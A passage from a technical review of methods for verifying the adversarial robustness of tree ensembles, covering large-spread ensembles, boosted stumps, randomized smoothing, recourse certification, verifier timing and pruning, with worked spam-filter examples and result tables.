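| MNIST | L∞ | 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s |
| MNIST | L0 | 3 | 23 s | 1 s |
| Webspam | L∞ | 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |
| Webspam | L0 | 3 | 902 s | 2 s |
| Webspam | L1 | 0.004 | 424 s | 5 s |

Across all 27 combinations of dataset, norm and budget, CARVE-GBM took 1 to 13 seconds, while the general verifiers took 1 to 3,448 seconds. CARVE-GBM's predictability is arguably a greater benefit than its speed, since a user of SILVA can't tell in advance whether a check will take seconds or an hour.

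The speed gap also widens as ensembles grow. On Fashion-MNIST, with at most 32 leaves per tree, CARVE-GBM was at least ten times as fast as the general verifiers for ensembles of 50 or more trees, and more than 400 times as fast in the best case with 125 trees. The general verifiers were limited to 30 seconds per input, so the true ratios may be higher.

The exception is MNIST under L∞, where SILVA was 13 times as fast as CARVE-GBM at the smallest budget and equally fast at the other two. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation, except that particular cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

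In the earlier accuracy tests, SILVA had ten seconds per image and still failed to resolve about a fifth of the MNIST images at a budget of 0.03. Those tests used the most accurate ordinary ensemble, without restricting its size to match that of a large-spread ensemble. On the ordinary ensemble of matching size, SILVA finished 500 images in three seconds. The difference in size most likely explains why verification was so much faster. If so, training a smaller ordinary ensemble would have made verification easy on MNIST, without any large-spread condition. Calzavara and colleagues do not report how accurate or robust the size-matched ensembles were, so it is unknown how much accuracy or robustness would be lost by doing this.

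A smaller ensemble was not enough for fast verification on the other two datasets. At the largest L∞ budget, SILVA still needed an average of 7 seconds per input on Fashion-MNIST and 4 on Webspam.

### Comparisons still missing

SILVA dates from 2020 and the integer program from 2015, and neither set of experiments includes a more recent verifier. Veritas is an obvious one to try, since Devos and colleagues found that it gave better bounds in less time than the tools available in 2020. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) also describes it as faster than the integer program.

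Cascioli and colleagues then made both methods faster for long lists of inputs. They noticed that successful attacks on one ensemble tend to change the same few features. On MNIST and Webspam, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of 10,000 attacks. Their method first searches for an attack that changes only these frequently changed features. The other features stay fixed, so it can remove every branch that can't be reached with their current values. If this search fails, it searches the full ensemble. This made the search 7.7 times as fast on average, and up to 35 times as fast.

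The shortcut would probably narrow CARVE-GBM's lead less than one would expect from the numbers. It saves time when an attack exists, but failing to find one among a few features doesn't rule out attacks that use other features. Proving that an input is robust still requires the full search, and in most of the large-spread experiments the great majority of inputs were robust.

The experiments also lack a comparison with ensembles trained to resist attacks. They show that large-spread ensembles are often more robust than ordinary ones, but a user who cares about robustness would first consider the many training methods designed for it.

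All the tasks have two classes, which makes the image datasets much easier than usual. One task, for example, is to separate 2s from 6s rather than recognise all ten digits. Users have to split larger problems into two-class ones, and *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) showed that naively verifying the parts can give incorrect results. Suppose each digit has its own scoring ensemble and the highest score wins. A proof that the score for "2" stays above its cut-off does not rule out an attack that lifts the score for "7" above the score for "2".

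The L∞ budgets were also small. The largest was 0.03, about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, and most were half that or less. Since the required gaps grow with the budget, these results provide little evidence about larger attacks.

Neither paper reports how much the results vary between training runs, although LSE chooses both its first tree and its threshold shifts at random. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may therefore be noise. The code for both methods is public, but no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) came closest, timing the verification of several kinds of robustly trained ensembles, but not large-spread ones.

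## Decision stumps and other designs with built-in guarantees

A decision stump is a tree with a single test and two leaves. In 2019, four years before the first work on large-spread ensembles, researchers found a fast exact check for boosted ensembles of stumps under L∞. The check works no matter how close together the thresholds are.

### Adding up the worst scores

Each stump tests one feature, so the stumps that test the same feature form a group whose total score depends only on that feature. An L∞ attacker can change each feature independently by up to k, so the lowest total score the attacker can reach is the sum of the lowest scores it can reach in each group.

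Suppose a spam filter consists of four stumps. Positive scores favour spam, and the cut-off is 0.

| Stump | Test | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at most 11 links | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | at most 14 links | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | at most 8 capitalised words | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | at most 5 capitalised words | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The spam message from the earlier examples, with 13 links and 9 capitalised words, scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. An attacker with a budget of 3 can choose any number of links from 10 to 16 and any number of capitalised words from 6 to 12:

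| Feature | Values | Score of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 10 to 11 | −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Links | 12 to 14 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Links | 15 to 16 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Capitalised words | 6 to 8 | −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Capitalised words | 9 to 12 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |

The lowest total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the filter is robust on this message. With a budget of 4, the attacker can also reach 5 capitalised words, where that group scores −0.7. The total then falls to −0.6, and the attack succeeds.

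Adding up each stump's worst score separately would give −0.4 for the budget of 3. That would be a false alarm, because no message has both at most 11 links and more than 14, so stumps A and B can't both give their worst score.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) turned this into an algorithm in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. For each feature, the algorithm sorts the thresholds within the attacker's reach and sweeps through them, keeping a running total of the group's score and recording the lowest value. Sorting is the slowest step, so an ensemble of T stumps takes O(T log T) time per input. The check also works for more than two classes, because the true class's score minus a rival's is also a sum of stumps.

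### Training on the worst case

Boosting chooses each new tree to reduce a loss, which is large when an example's score is far on the wrong side of the cut-off. Andriushchenko and Hein replaced each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause by altering that example. For stumps, the sweep computes this worst-case loss exactly.

A new stump affects only one group, so the other groups' worst scores stay the same. For a fixed threshold, the total loss is a convex function of the stump's two leaf scores, so a simple search finds the best pair. The loss can change only when the threshold enters or leaves the range an attacker can reach from some training example. With n examples, the algorithm therefore tries at most 2n thresholds per feature, which takes O(n² T log T) time.

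This objective favours thresholds far from the data. Suppose one class has the value 0.1, the other has 0.9, and the budget is 0.3. Any threshold from 0.1 up to 0.9 separates the unaltered examples, but only those between 0.4 and 0.6 still do after an attack.

The table gives the results for four of the eight two-class datasets. Error under attack is the share of test inputs on which the model is not robust.

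| Dataset | Budget | Error, ordinary stumps | Error, robust stumps | Error under attack, ordinary | Error under attack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 98.5% | 10.9% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 99.9% | 9.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 2.4% | 5.7% | 100% | 10.8% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 42.8% | 22.6% |

Andriushchenko and Hein also trained stumps on the cruder bound, which adds up each stump's worst leaf. Neither it nor the exact objective was consistently better, and training with the cruder bound took about a quarter of the time. An exact bound seems to matter more for checking a finished stump ensemble than for training it.

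For deeper trees, they had only the cruder limit, because one tree can test several features and the groups are no longer separate. Computing this limit takes time proportional to the number of leaves. For ordinary trees of depth 4 on the MNIST task, the limit on error under attack was 100%, while the true error was 89.6%. For trees trained to minimise the limit, it was 4.1% against a true 3.8%, and on all eight datasets it was within 0.5 percentage points of the true error. Training can therefore make a fast check nearly exact without restricting the thresholds, but no theorem guarantees this for every model.

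These deeper trees also had a lower error under attack than robust stumps on seven of the eight datasets. On MNIST with all ten digits, trees of depth up to 30 had a provable error of 12.5% for a budget of 0.3, compared with 19.3% for the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained for easy verification and 8.05% for the best network in the comparison.

### Stumps under other norms

The fast check works only when the attacker has a separate budget for each feature. Under norms between L0 and L∞, such as L1 and L2, all features share one budget. The knapsack proof by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, shows that exact verification is then NP-complete, even with one stump per feature.

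Verification remains easy for L0 because every changed feature counts equally toward the limit. The verifier computes how far each feature alone could lower the score and adds up the k largest drops. In the example, changing the number of links can lower the score by 0.8, and changing the number of capitalised words can lower it by 1.2. An attacker who may change only one feature can lower the score to 0.2 and fails, but one who may change both can lower it to −0.6 and succeeds. The check takes O(T + d log d) time for d features.

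Calzavara and colleagues later wrote that this work had extended the NP-completeness result to stump ensembles, without mentioning that L0 and L∞ are exceptions.

Training for robustness under one norm may give little robustness under another. Wang and colleagues tested stumps trained for L∞ robustness against an attacker who could change a single feature. They found that 95.6% of test inputs in the breast cancer data, and all of those in a diabetes dataset, were either misclassified or vulnerable to this attack.

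Their own training method, which uses a rounded knapsack table, did better under L1 but much worse under L2. On MNIST 2s and 6s with an L2 budget of 0.8, it could prove robustness on only 23.0% of test images, and the ordinary error rate rose from 2.8% to 13.7%.

### Smoothing a stump ensemble

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) avoids the knapsack problem by changing the model that makes the prediction. The method builds on randomized smoothing, which predicts the class that the original model gives most often across copies of an input with random noise added. A small change to the input shifts these copies only slightly, so it can't alter their class probabilities much.

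Let p be the probability of the more likely of two classes. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no change with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed prediction. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If the noise is uniform between −λ and λ on each feature, the corresponding L1 limit is 2λ(p − ½).

For most models, p has to be estimated from samples, typically 100,000 per input. The guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and even if all 100,000 samples agree, the L2 limit can't exceed about 3.8σ.

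For stumps, Horváth and colleagues compute p exactly. They group the stumps by feature, as in the L∞ check. The noise on different features is independent, so the groups' scores are independent too. The algorithm fills in a table with one row per feature and one column per possible total score. Each entry is the probability that the groups so far add up to that total, and each new row combines the previous one with the possible scores of the next group.

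They first round the leaf scores to a grid, usually of 100 values, to keep the table small. The smoothed model itself uses the rounded scores, so the rounding adds no error to the guarantee. Checking about 2,000 MNIST images on an ensemble of more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. In the spam example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4. The four-stump filter misses a noisy copy of the message only if the copy has at most 5 capitalised words (probability 15.9%) and either at most 11 links or more than 14 (71.0%). The probability of both is 11.3%, so p is 88.7% and the smoothed prediction is safe up to an L2 change of about 4.85.

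Yet removing 2 links and 4 capitalised words, a change of only 4.47, makes the original filter miss the spam. The smoothed filter still flags the altered message because the original filter classifies 64% of the message's noisy copies as spam. A user who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the smoothed filter.

Stumps also need training that takes the noise into account. On the breast cancer data, smoothing an ensemble trained on clean data gave an accuracy of 26.3%, but choosing thresholds and leaf scores for the noisy distribution gave 100%. With this training and boosting, the results improved greatly on those of Wang and colleagues:

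| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Accuracy, Wang and colleagues | Accuracy, smoothed | Proved robust, Wang and colleagues | Proved robust, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | L2 | 0.8 | 86.3% | 96.3% | 23.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | L2 | 0.8 | 95.6% | 99.2% | 63.4% | 96.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | L2 | 0.4 | 75.5% | 91.0% | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | L1 | 1.0 | 92.3% | 96.6% | 66.5% | 94.1% |

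Smoothing may not account for the whole improvement, because Horváth and colleagues used more than 500 stumps on the task with 2s and 6s, while Wang and colleagues used 40 for their L1 result.

Tabular data often include categories such as occupation, to which Gaussian noise does not apply. Horváth and colleagues add no noise to these features, and instead find the category changes that would do the most damage and shift the distribution of scores by that amount. The resulting guarantee covers an attacker who changes both the numerical features and up to a set number of categorical ones. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the average accuracy over the two classes was 77.5%. It was 63.3% with a guarantee against L2 changes of 0.75, and 47.4% if the attacker could also change one of the eight categorical features.

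*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends joint guarantees beyond trees, mainly to safety filters that read text and images together. In a preliminary test with a linear classifier on the Adult dataset, the method certified nothing beyond an L2 change of 0.75 when the attacker could change two discrete features.

Horváth and colleagues note that their method does not handle arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees. Such trees may share features, so their scores under noise are not independent. The calculation should still work if no two trees share a feature, the condition that large-spread ensembles meet under L0.

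### Stumps compared with large-spread trees

Unlike a large-spread ensemble, an ensemble of stumps can test the same feature any number of times, at any thresholds. In the example, the stumps on links use thresholds of 11 and 14, but a large-spread ensemble with a budget of 3 would need them to be more than 6 apart. The restriction on stumps is instead that their sum can't express an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

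Suppose a message is spam when exactly one of two features is high. In a stump ensemble, the scores for low–low and high–high add up to the same total as the scores for low–high and high–low, because both pairs contain each feature once at each level. Classifying all four cases correctly would require the first total to be negative and the second to be nonnegative, so no stump ensemble can represent this rule. A single tree of depth 2 can, and a large-spread ensemble may contain such a tree.

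| | Boosted stumps | Large-spread boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions between features | None | Within each tree |
| Same feature in several trees | Always allowed | Only with thresholds more than 2k apart, and never under L0 |
| Budgets that allow a fast exact check under L∞ | All | Those below half the spread |
| Exact check under L0 and L∞ | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Exact check under L1 and L2 | NP-hard | NP-hard |

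The last two rows match partly because the classes overlap: the ensembles in the hardness proofs, with one stump per feature, belong to both.

The experiments by Andriushchenko and Hein give a rough idea of how much interactions between features improve accuracy. With ordinary training, stumps made more errors than trees of depth 4 on seven of the eight datasets, by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. On MNIST 2s and 6s, for example, the error rate was 1.7% for stumps and 0.4% for trees. On the eighth dataset, a pair of traffic signs, the stumps were more accurate.

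Stumps have a clear advantage when the budget is large. The L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST is ten times the largest that Calzavara and colleagues tried. A large-spread ensemble would need gaps of more than 0.6, so at most two trees could use any one pixel. Under L1, the smoothed stumps were provably robust on 94.1% of the 2s and 6s, compared with 84% for the large-spread boosted ensemble, even though the stumps' budget was more than six times as large. The stumps were slightly less accurate.

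That comparison favours the stumps, because Horváth and colleagues trained them for robustness while Calzavara and colleagues tuned their large-spread ensembles for accuracy. It still suggests that large-spread ensembles could gain a lot from a robust training objective.

### CERBO: certifying that a change will work

A different kind of guarantee is for people who want a prediction to change. Someone refused a loan may ask what they could do to get it, a problem researchers call algorithmic recourse. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) trains boosted trees so that many rejected people can make a manageable change that is certain to reverse the decision.

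The user specifies which features a person can change, in which direction, and how much effort each change takes. In the experiments, effort is the total change in percentiles across features. Moving from the 40th to the 50th percentile of income and from the 60th to the 65th of savings takes a total effort of 0.15.

To certify a change, CERBO goes through the trees in order and keeps a box of inputs and a running score, called the credit. At each tree's root, it considers whichever of the two branches the person can still reach. For each one, it finds the lowest score among the leaves still reachable below it, and it picks the branch where this score is highest. It then narrows the box to that branch and adds the score to the credit.

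Every affordable point in the final box has a total score at least as high as the credit, so if the credit is positive, moving the person to the nearest point in the box guarantees approval.

Suppose one stump gives +2 if savings exceed a threshold and −1 otherwise, and another does the same for income. An applicant below both thresholds scores −2 and can cross either one, but not both. CERBO selects higher savings, and the credit becomes 2. The applicant can't also raise income, so the second stump adds −1. The final credit is 1, which certifies that raising savings alone is enough to make the score positive.

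The sum of worst leaves that Andriushchenko and Hein used could never certify this. A rejected person is always allowed to make no change, so the sum is never above their original failing score. RABIT, an earlier method for training boosted trees with recourse, relies on such a sum.

CERBO also uses the credit during training. After each tree, it computes the share of rejected training examples with a certified change and adjusts the weight on recourse to bring that share closer to the user's requested rate. On Adult, with 32,000 training rows, training took 201 seconds, compared with 156 for RABIT. Certification took a median of 0.6 to 1.9 milliseconds per person on most datasets and about 10 milliseconds on one with 51 features. An exact solver took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds.

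A credit of zero or less does not show whether a rejected person has a change within budget. On CERBO's own models, the exact solver found such a change for 79% of a sample of rejected people, a heuristic search found one for 77%, and the certificate covered 57%. On ordinary boosted models from two standard libraries, the certificate covered between 0.1% and 23% of rejected people, depending on the dataset and budget. Like the quickly computed limit for robust trees, the certificate works much better on models trained for it.

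On a credit dataset, under RABIT's own test procedure, the share of people who were either accepted or had a feasible change that would get them accepted rose from 90.0% to 99.2%, with no significant difference in accuracy.

CERBO can also use a separate sample of people to guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, a minimum rate of recourse among new applicants. The guarantee does not apply to any particular person, and it assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the sample.

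Robustness requires that no change within the budget alters a correct prediction, while recourse requires only that some change reverses a rejection. For the same changes and budget, a rejected applicant on whom the model is robust has no recourse, because any change that reversed the rejection would in effect be a successful attack. A lender that wants both guarantees has to separate the changes it wants to reward, such as paying off debt, from those it wants the model to resist, such as misreported income. Even then, as Hossain and colleagues point out, a change that reverses the decision may not improve the outcome the model is meant to predict.

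## What determines verification time in an unrestricted ensemble

Most tree ensembles in use are neither large-spread nor made of stumps, so verifying them requires a general method such as SILVA, Veritas or an integer program. The same tool may take milliseconds on one model and hours on another of similar size. The time depends largely on how many leaves of each tree the attacker can reach and on which combinations of those leaves a single input can reach.

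### Counting the combinations

Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. A verifier therefore searches for a combination of reachable leaves, one per tree, that gives the wrong prediction and that a single input within the budget can reach. The number of candidate combinations is the product of the number of reachable leaves in each tree.

Suppose an ensemble has 100 trees. For a particular input, 20 of them have three reachable leaves each and the other 80 have one. Different ways of shrinking this ensemble have very different effects:

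| Change | Trees left | Candidate combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 |
| Remove the 80 trees with one reachable leaf | 20 | 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 |
| Remove ten trees with three reachable leaves | 90 | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 |
| Remove one split from each of the 20 trees, leaving two reachable leaves | 100 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |

A tree with only one reachable leaf for a given input adds the same score whatever the attacker does, so removing it barely shortens the search. The same tree may have several reachable leaves for other inputs in a test set, and removing it can shorten the search for those. Permanent pruning can therefore speed up verification enormously or hardly at all, depending on which trees and splits it removes.

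A larger budget lets the attacker reach more leaves. If the attacker may choose any input, every leaf is reachable, and B full trees of depth d have 2^(dB) combinations of leaves. Some verification questions cover all inputs. For example, *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks whether models of earthquake ground movement always obey physical rules. Robustness is easier to verify because it concerns only the neighbourhood of one input.

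Many combinations are impossible because their tests conflict, like those at 10 and 12 in the earlier three-tree example. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) gives a two-tree example in which such a conflict rules out one of the four combinations.

How many survive depends on how the splits are spread over the features. Suppose each of the 20 trees has two thresholds within the attacker's reach:

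- If all 40 thresholds are on one feature, they cut its range into at most 41 intervals, so at most 41 combinations are possible.
- If each tree tests the same two features once, each feature has at most 21 intervals, which gives at most 21² = 441 combinations.
- If no two trees share a feature, an L∞ attacker can produce all 3.5 billion.

Chen and colleagues proved that, for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification under L∞ takes time at most on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. With a small, fixed number of features, the time is therefore polynomial in the size of the ensemble. For images with 784 pixels, (2Kn)^d is too large to be a useful limit.

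The count is only an upper limit on the work, however. In a large-spread ensemble, every combination of reachable leaves is possible under L∞, yet verification is easy because the attacker can choose the best leaf in each tree independently. Verification is hard when only some leaves conflict, and the verifier has to work out which conflicts prevent the attacker from changing the prediction.

### Searching the graph of leaves

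Chen and colleagues search a graph in which an edge joins any two reachable leaves whose boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a set of mutually joined leaves contains at most one from each tree.

Checking pairs is enough because if every two boxes overlap, they all share a common region. Each box allows a range of values for each feature. If every two ranges for a feature overlap, the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit, so the values between them lie in every range. This holds for each feature separately. The inputs an L∞ attacker can reach also form a box, so if that box overlaps each of the others, the common region contains a point within the attacker's budget.

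Finding the worst set of joined leaves can take exponential time, so Chen and colleagues compute a series of increasingly tight bounds. The earlier spam filter with four stumps shows how. For the message with 13 links and 9 capitalised words, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 3 can reach these leaves:

| Stump | Reachable leaves and scores |
|---|---|
| A | at most 11 links: −0.3; more than 11: 0.5 |
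| B | at most 14 links: 0.4; more than 14: −0.2 |
| C | at most 8 capitalised words: −0.1; more than 8: 0.3 |
| D | more than 5 capitalised words: 0.2 |

The crudest bound ignores the edges and adds up the lowest scores, which gives the false alarm of −0.4 described earlier.

The algorithm then merges the trees in small groups. A and B have three possible pairs of leaves, with total scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. C and D have two, with totals of 0.1 and 0.5. Each pair becomes a new node with its own box. The lowest scores now add up to 0.2, so the filter is robust on this message.

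A larger ensemble needs more rounds. If the algorithm merges two groups at a time, the groups grow from single trees to two trees, four, eight and so on. The last round gives the exact answer, but the number of nodes can grow exponentially along the way. The user can stop after any round and keep the bound reached so far.

The bound depends on which trees are merged. Merging A with C and B with D leaves it at −0.4, because the only conflict is between A and B. Chen and colleagues also describe a refinement that needs less computation and checks edges only between neighbouring trees in the list. Its result similarly depends on the order of the trees.

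Verification time also depends on the margin. If D's reachable leaf scored 0.7 instead of 0.2, the crudest bound would be 0.1 and the proof would need no merging. Inputs near the decision boundary therefore tend to take longer to verify, even when the number of combinations is the same.

On ordinary boosted ensembles for nine classification tasks, stopping verification early gave a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful attack. The bound averaged between 66% and 100% of the true minimum, depending on the task, and computing it was 3.4 to 3,163 times as fast as integer programming. The largest speedup was on particle physics data, where the time per input fell from 68 minutes to 1.3 seconds and the bound was 79% of the true minimum.

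Devos and colleagues point out that the merging proceeds in a few large steps, each exponentially harder than the one before, so it often stalls early. Most of the merging also does not improve the bound. Their verifier, Veritas, instead adds one leaf at a time and always extends the most promising partial combination. It ranks each combination by the total score of the leaves chosen so far plus the best score among the compatible leaves in each remaining tree.

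In the spam example, Veritas would start with the two leaves of A. Choosing "at most 11 links" rules out B's harmful leaf, so the total can't fall below −0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.2. Choosing "more than 11 links" gives a minimum of 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete after one step.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on 12,600 bound calculations for an MNIST model. Veritas matched merging's best bound in less time in 98% of cases, and was more than 1,000 times as fast in 59%. In another test, they made random questions easier or harder by varying the share of reachable leaves from 10% to nearly all. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging, but its bounds became looser as the ensembles gained trees or the trees got deeper.

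### Simplifying the model for one input

Before it starts to search, a verifier can discard every leaf that the attacker cannot reach. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) that this never changes the answer. Their tool, VeriGB, translates a boosted ensemble into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula containing arithmetic has a solution. VeriGB omits the parts of the formula that represent unreachable leaves, because they can't be true.

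With an L∞ budget of 3, the message with 9 capitalised words can reach three leaves of the toy filter's single tree, and the message with 12 can reach two. Twenty trees like this one would have up to 3²⁰ combinations of reachable leaves for the first message and up to 2²⁰ for the second.

The simplified ensemble is a temporary copy made for one verification query. The deployed model does not change, and the next input needs its own copy.

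Under L1, removing unreachable leaves is just as safe but simplifies verification less, because the solver still has to track the total change across all trees.

Even with this simplification, VeriGB ran into trouble as ensembles grew. Einziger and colleagues checked 200 MNIST images, allowing ten minutes for each and letting the attacker change every pixel by one brightness level:

| Maximum depth | Trees | Accuracy | Checks that timed out |
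|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 20 | 94.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 60% |

At depth 8, going from 50 to 100 trees raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points but increased the share of timeouts from 6% to 41.5%, so a slightly less accurate model can be far easier to verify.

Using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones can prevent timeouts, but it can also reduce the share of images on which the ensemble is proved robust. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 4 had the same accuracy, 95.6%, as the ensemble of 20 trees of depth 10. VeriGB timed out on 3% of images for the shallow ensemble and on none for the deep one. However, it proved the shallow ensemble robust on 53% of images and the deep one on only 39.5%.

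VeriGB performed much better on models that predict house prices. It had no timeouts on ensembles with fewer than 500 trees, and a 16% timeout rate with 500. The attacker could change only 6 of the 19 features, those that measure floor or land area, so most trees probably had few reachable leaves. VeriGB also checked a different property, whether the predicted price could move by more than $100,000.

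### Searching only the features that attacks use

Cascioli and colleagues simplify the ensemble further by fixing the features that successful attacks rarely change. In their example, a tree tests whether height is below 200 and then, on one branch, whether age is below 50. If the person is 55 and age is fixed, the age test has only one possible outcome, so the verifier can remove the test and the leaf for people under 50.

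The method picks the features by counting how often each one changes in attacks on the first few hundred inputs. It starts with the most frequently changed 5%. If a search limited to these features misses too many of the attacks that the full search finds, it tries 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40%. The aim is to miss fewer than 25% of attacks, with 90% confidence. In experiments on ten datasets, the method kept 17% of the features on average and missed 7.5% of the attacks, with a worst case of 17.1%.

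Any attack the restricted search finds also works on the full ensemble, because the altered input never enters the removed branches. If the restricted search finds no attack, running the full search gives the same guarantee as the original verifier.

This fallback removes much of the speedup. The restricted search alone was on average 9 times as fast as the full search, and up to 36 times as fast. With the fallback, it was on average 4 times as fast, and up to about 20 times. The preprint's 7.7-fold average also excludes the fallback.

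These averages come mostly from inputs that can be attacked. For example, on boosted MNIST models with the integer program, the restricted search failed on 4.0% of inputs, and the full search then found an attack on practically all of those. The experiment therefore included almost no robust inputs, for which the restricted search only adds time. Cascioli and colleagues limit this added time by stopping the restricted search after 1 second with the integer program or 0.1 seconds with Veritas, compared with a minute for the full search.

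The fallback preserves the measured share of robust inputs, as long as the full search finishes, but not the measured distance to the nearest attack. Once the restricted search finds an attack, the method skips the full search, which may have found a nearer one, so the average attack distances are too large. The method also brought no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features.

### How the training method affects verification time

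Benedict Gerlach, Marie Anastacio and Holger Hoos compared training methods by verification time in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They solved the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues with SCIP, an open-source solver.

The first experiments used ordinary random forests of 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. For each forest, a solver was used to search for the L∞ budget at which attacks succeed on about 10% of correctly classified inputs. Solver time grew exponentially, or at least as a steep polynomial, with both depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times as fast. On the larger datasets, the solver took longer on deeper forests even though they were vulnerable to smaller changes, which left it a smaller region to examine.

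They then compared eight training methods on six datasets covering wine, radar signals, credit, income, malware and payment fraud. The methods were ordinary forests, ordinary boosting, four kinds of forest trained for robustness and two kinds of robust boosting. Each method had up to 48 hours per dataset for tuning, training and verification. They repeated the experiment seven times.

Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and on each dataset the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Ordinary boosted ensembles and one of the robust kinds were the fastest to verify. Most forests took about ten times as long, whether or not they were trained for robustness.

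Among the methods that produced robust models, slow training tended to go with fast verification. On the fraud data, GROOT, a kind of robust forest, trained in 2.5 seconds, while the robust boosted stumps of Andriushchenko and Hein took 2,823 seconds. They were about equally robust, at 76% and 78%. GROOT forests generally took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while the stumps took about a tenth as long. The stumps could have been verified even faster with the exact L∞ sweep described earlier, which needs no solver. Gerlach and colleagues see no reason why training time and verification time should trade off against each other.

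Fast verification did not always indicate a good model. On the fraud data, the ordinary boosted ensemble was robust on only 3% of inputs. A solver can stop as soon as it finds an attack, so a very fragile model may be quick to verify for that reason alone.

The cause of the gap between boosting and forests is uncertain. Gerlach and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the ensembles differed in depth and number of trees. They could not tell how much of the gap came from size and how much from how each method places its splits, although they believe size alone can't explain it.

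Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had compared forests and boosted ensembles with the same maximum depth and number of trees. The task was to predict from six features whether two moving vehicles would collide, and the L∞ budget was 0.05. They also repeated the experiment after adding 25 noisy copies of each training example. Their verifier, VoTE, took these times in seconds on 3,000 test inputs:

| Maximum depth | Trees | Forest | Boosted | Forest, noisy training | Boosted, noisy training |
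|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 56 | 26 | 209 | 44 |
| 10 | 25 | 286 | 69 | 904 | 142 |
| 15 | 20 | 273 | 222 | 2,779 | 391 |
| 15 | 25 | 1,651 | 511 | 12,833 | 1,642 |

With ordinary training data, the forests took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long to verify as the boosted ensembles. This suggests that size accounts for part of the tenfold gap but not all of it.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of boosting, because CatBoost, the library that trained the boosted ensembles, uses the same test at every node on a given level of a tree. A boosted tree of depth 10 therefore has at most 10 different tests, while a forest tree of the same depth can have 1,023.

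Forests trained on noisy data took 3 to 10 times as long to verify at these sizes, but at depth 20 with 25 trees the time rose 21-fold, from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that many branches in the original forests ended before the maximum depth, which left fewer combinations to search. The noise probably made the trees fuller, so forests with the same settings took longer to verify.

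The noisy data that slowed verification also made the forests more robust, by up to 10.5 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues verified boosted ensembles with integer programming, robustly trained ones took longer than ordinary ones on four of nine tasks and less time on the other five. On MNIST 2s and 6s, robust training raised the average time from 23 to 91.5 seconds. The solver had to find the smallest successful attack, which was on average more than five times as large for the robust ensemble, so it probably had many more reachable leaves to rule out.

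## Pruning that accepts small losses in accuracy

A trained ensemble often contains far more tests than its accuracy requires. Lossy pruning removes trees or subtrees even if some predictions change, as long as accuracy on held-out data stays close to the original. It works on a model that is already trained, so the training method does not have to change.

In *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning*, Devos, Martens and colleagues (2025) give two main reasons for pruning. Verification time is often exponential in the ensemble's size, and a smaller model uses less energy on battery-powered devices. Their method, LOP, shrank boosted ensembles 50-fold on average.

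### How LOP prunes one level at a time

LOP works down from the roots. At each level, it assigns every subtree that starts there a coefficient c, which multiplies the scores in the subtree's leaves, and a bias b, which is added to them. If c is 0, the subtree gives the score b to every input that enters it, so a single leaf can replace it. At the root level, a coefficient of 0 removes a whole tree, and one shared bias is enough because every input passes through every root.

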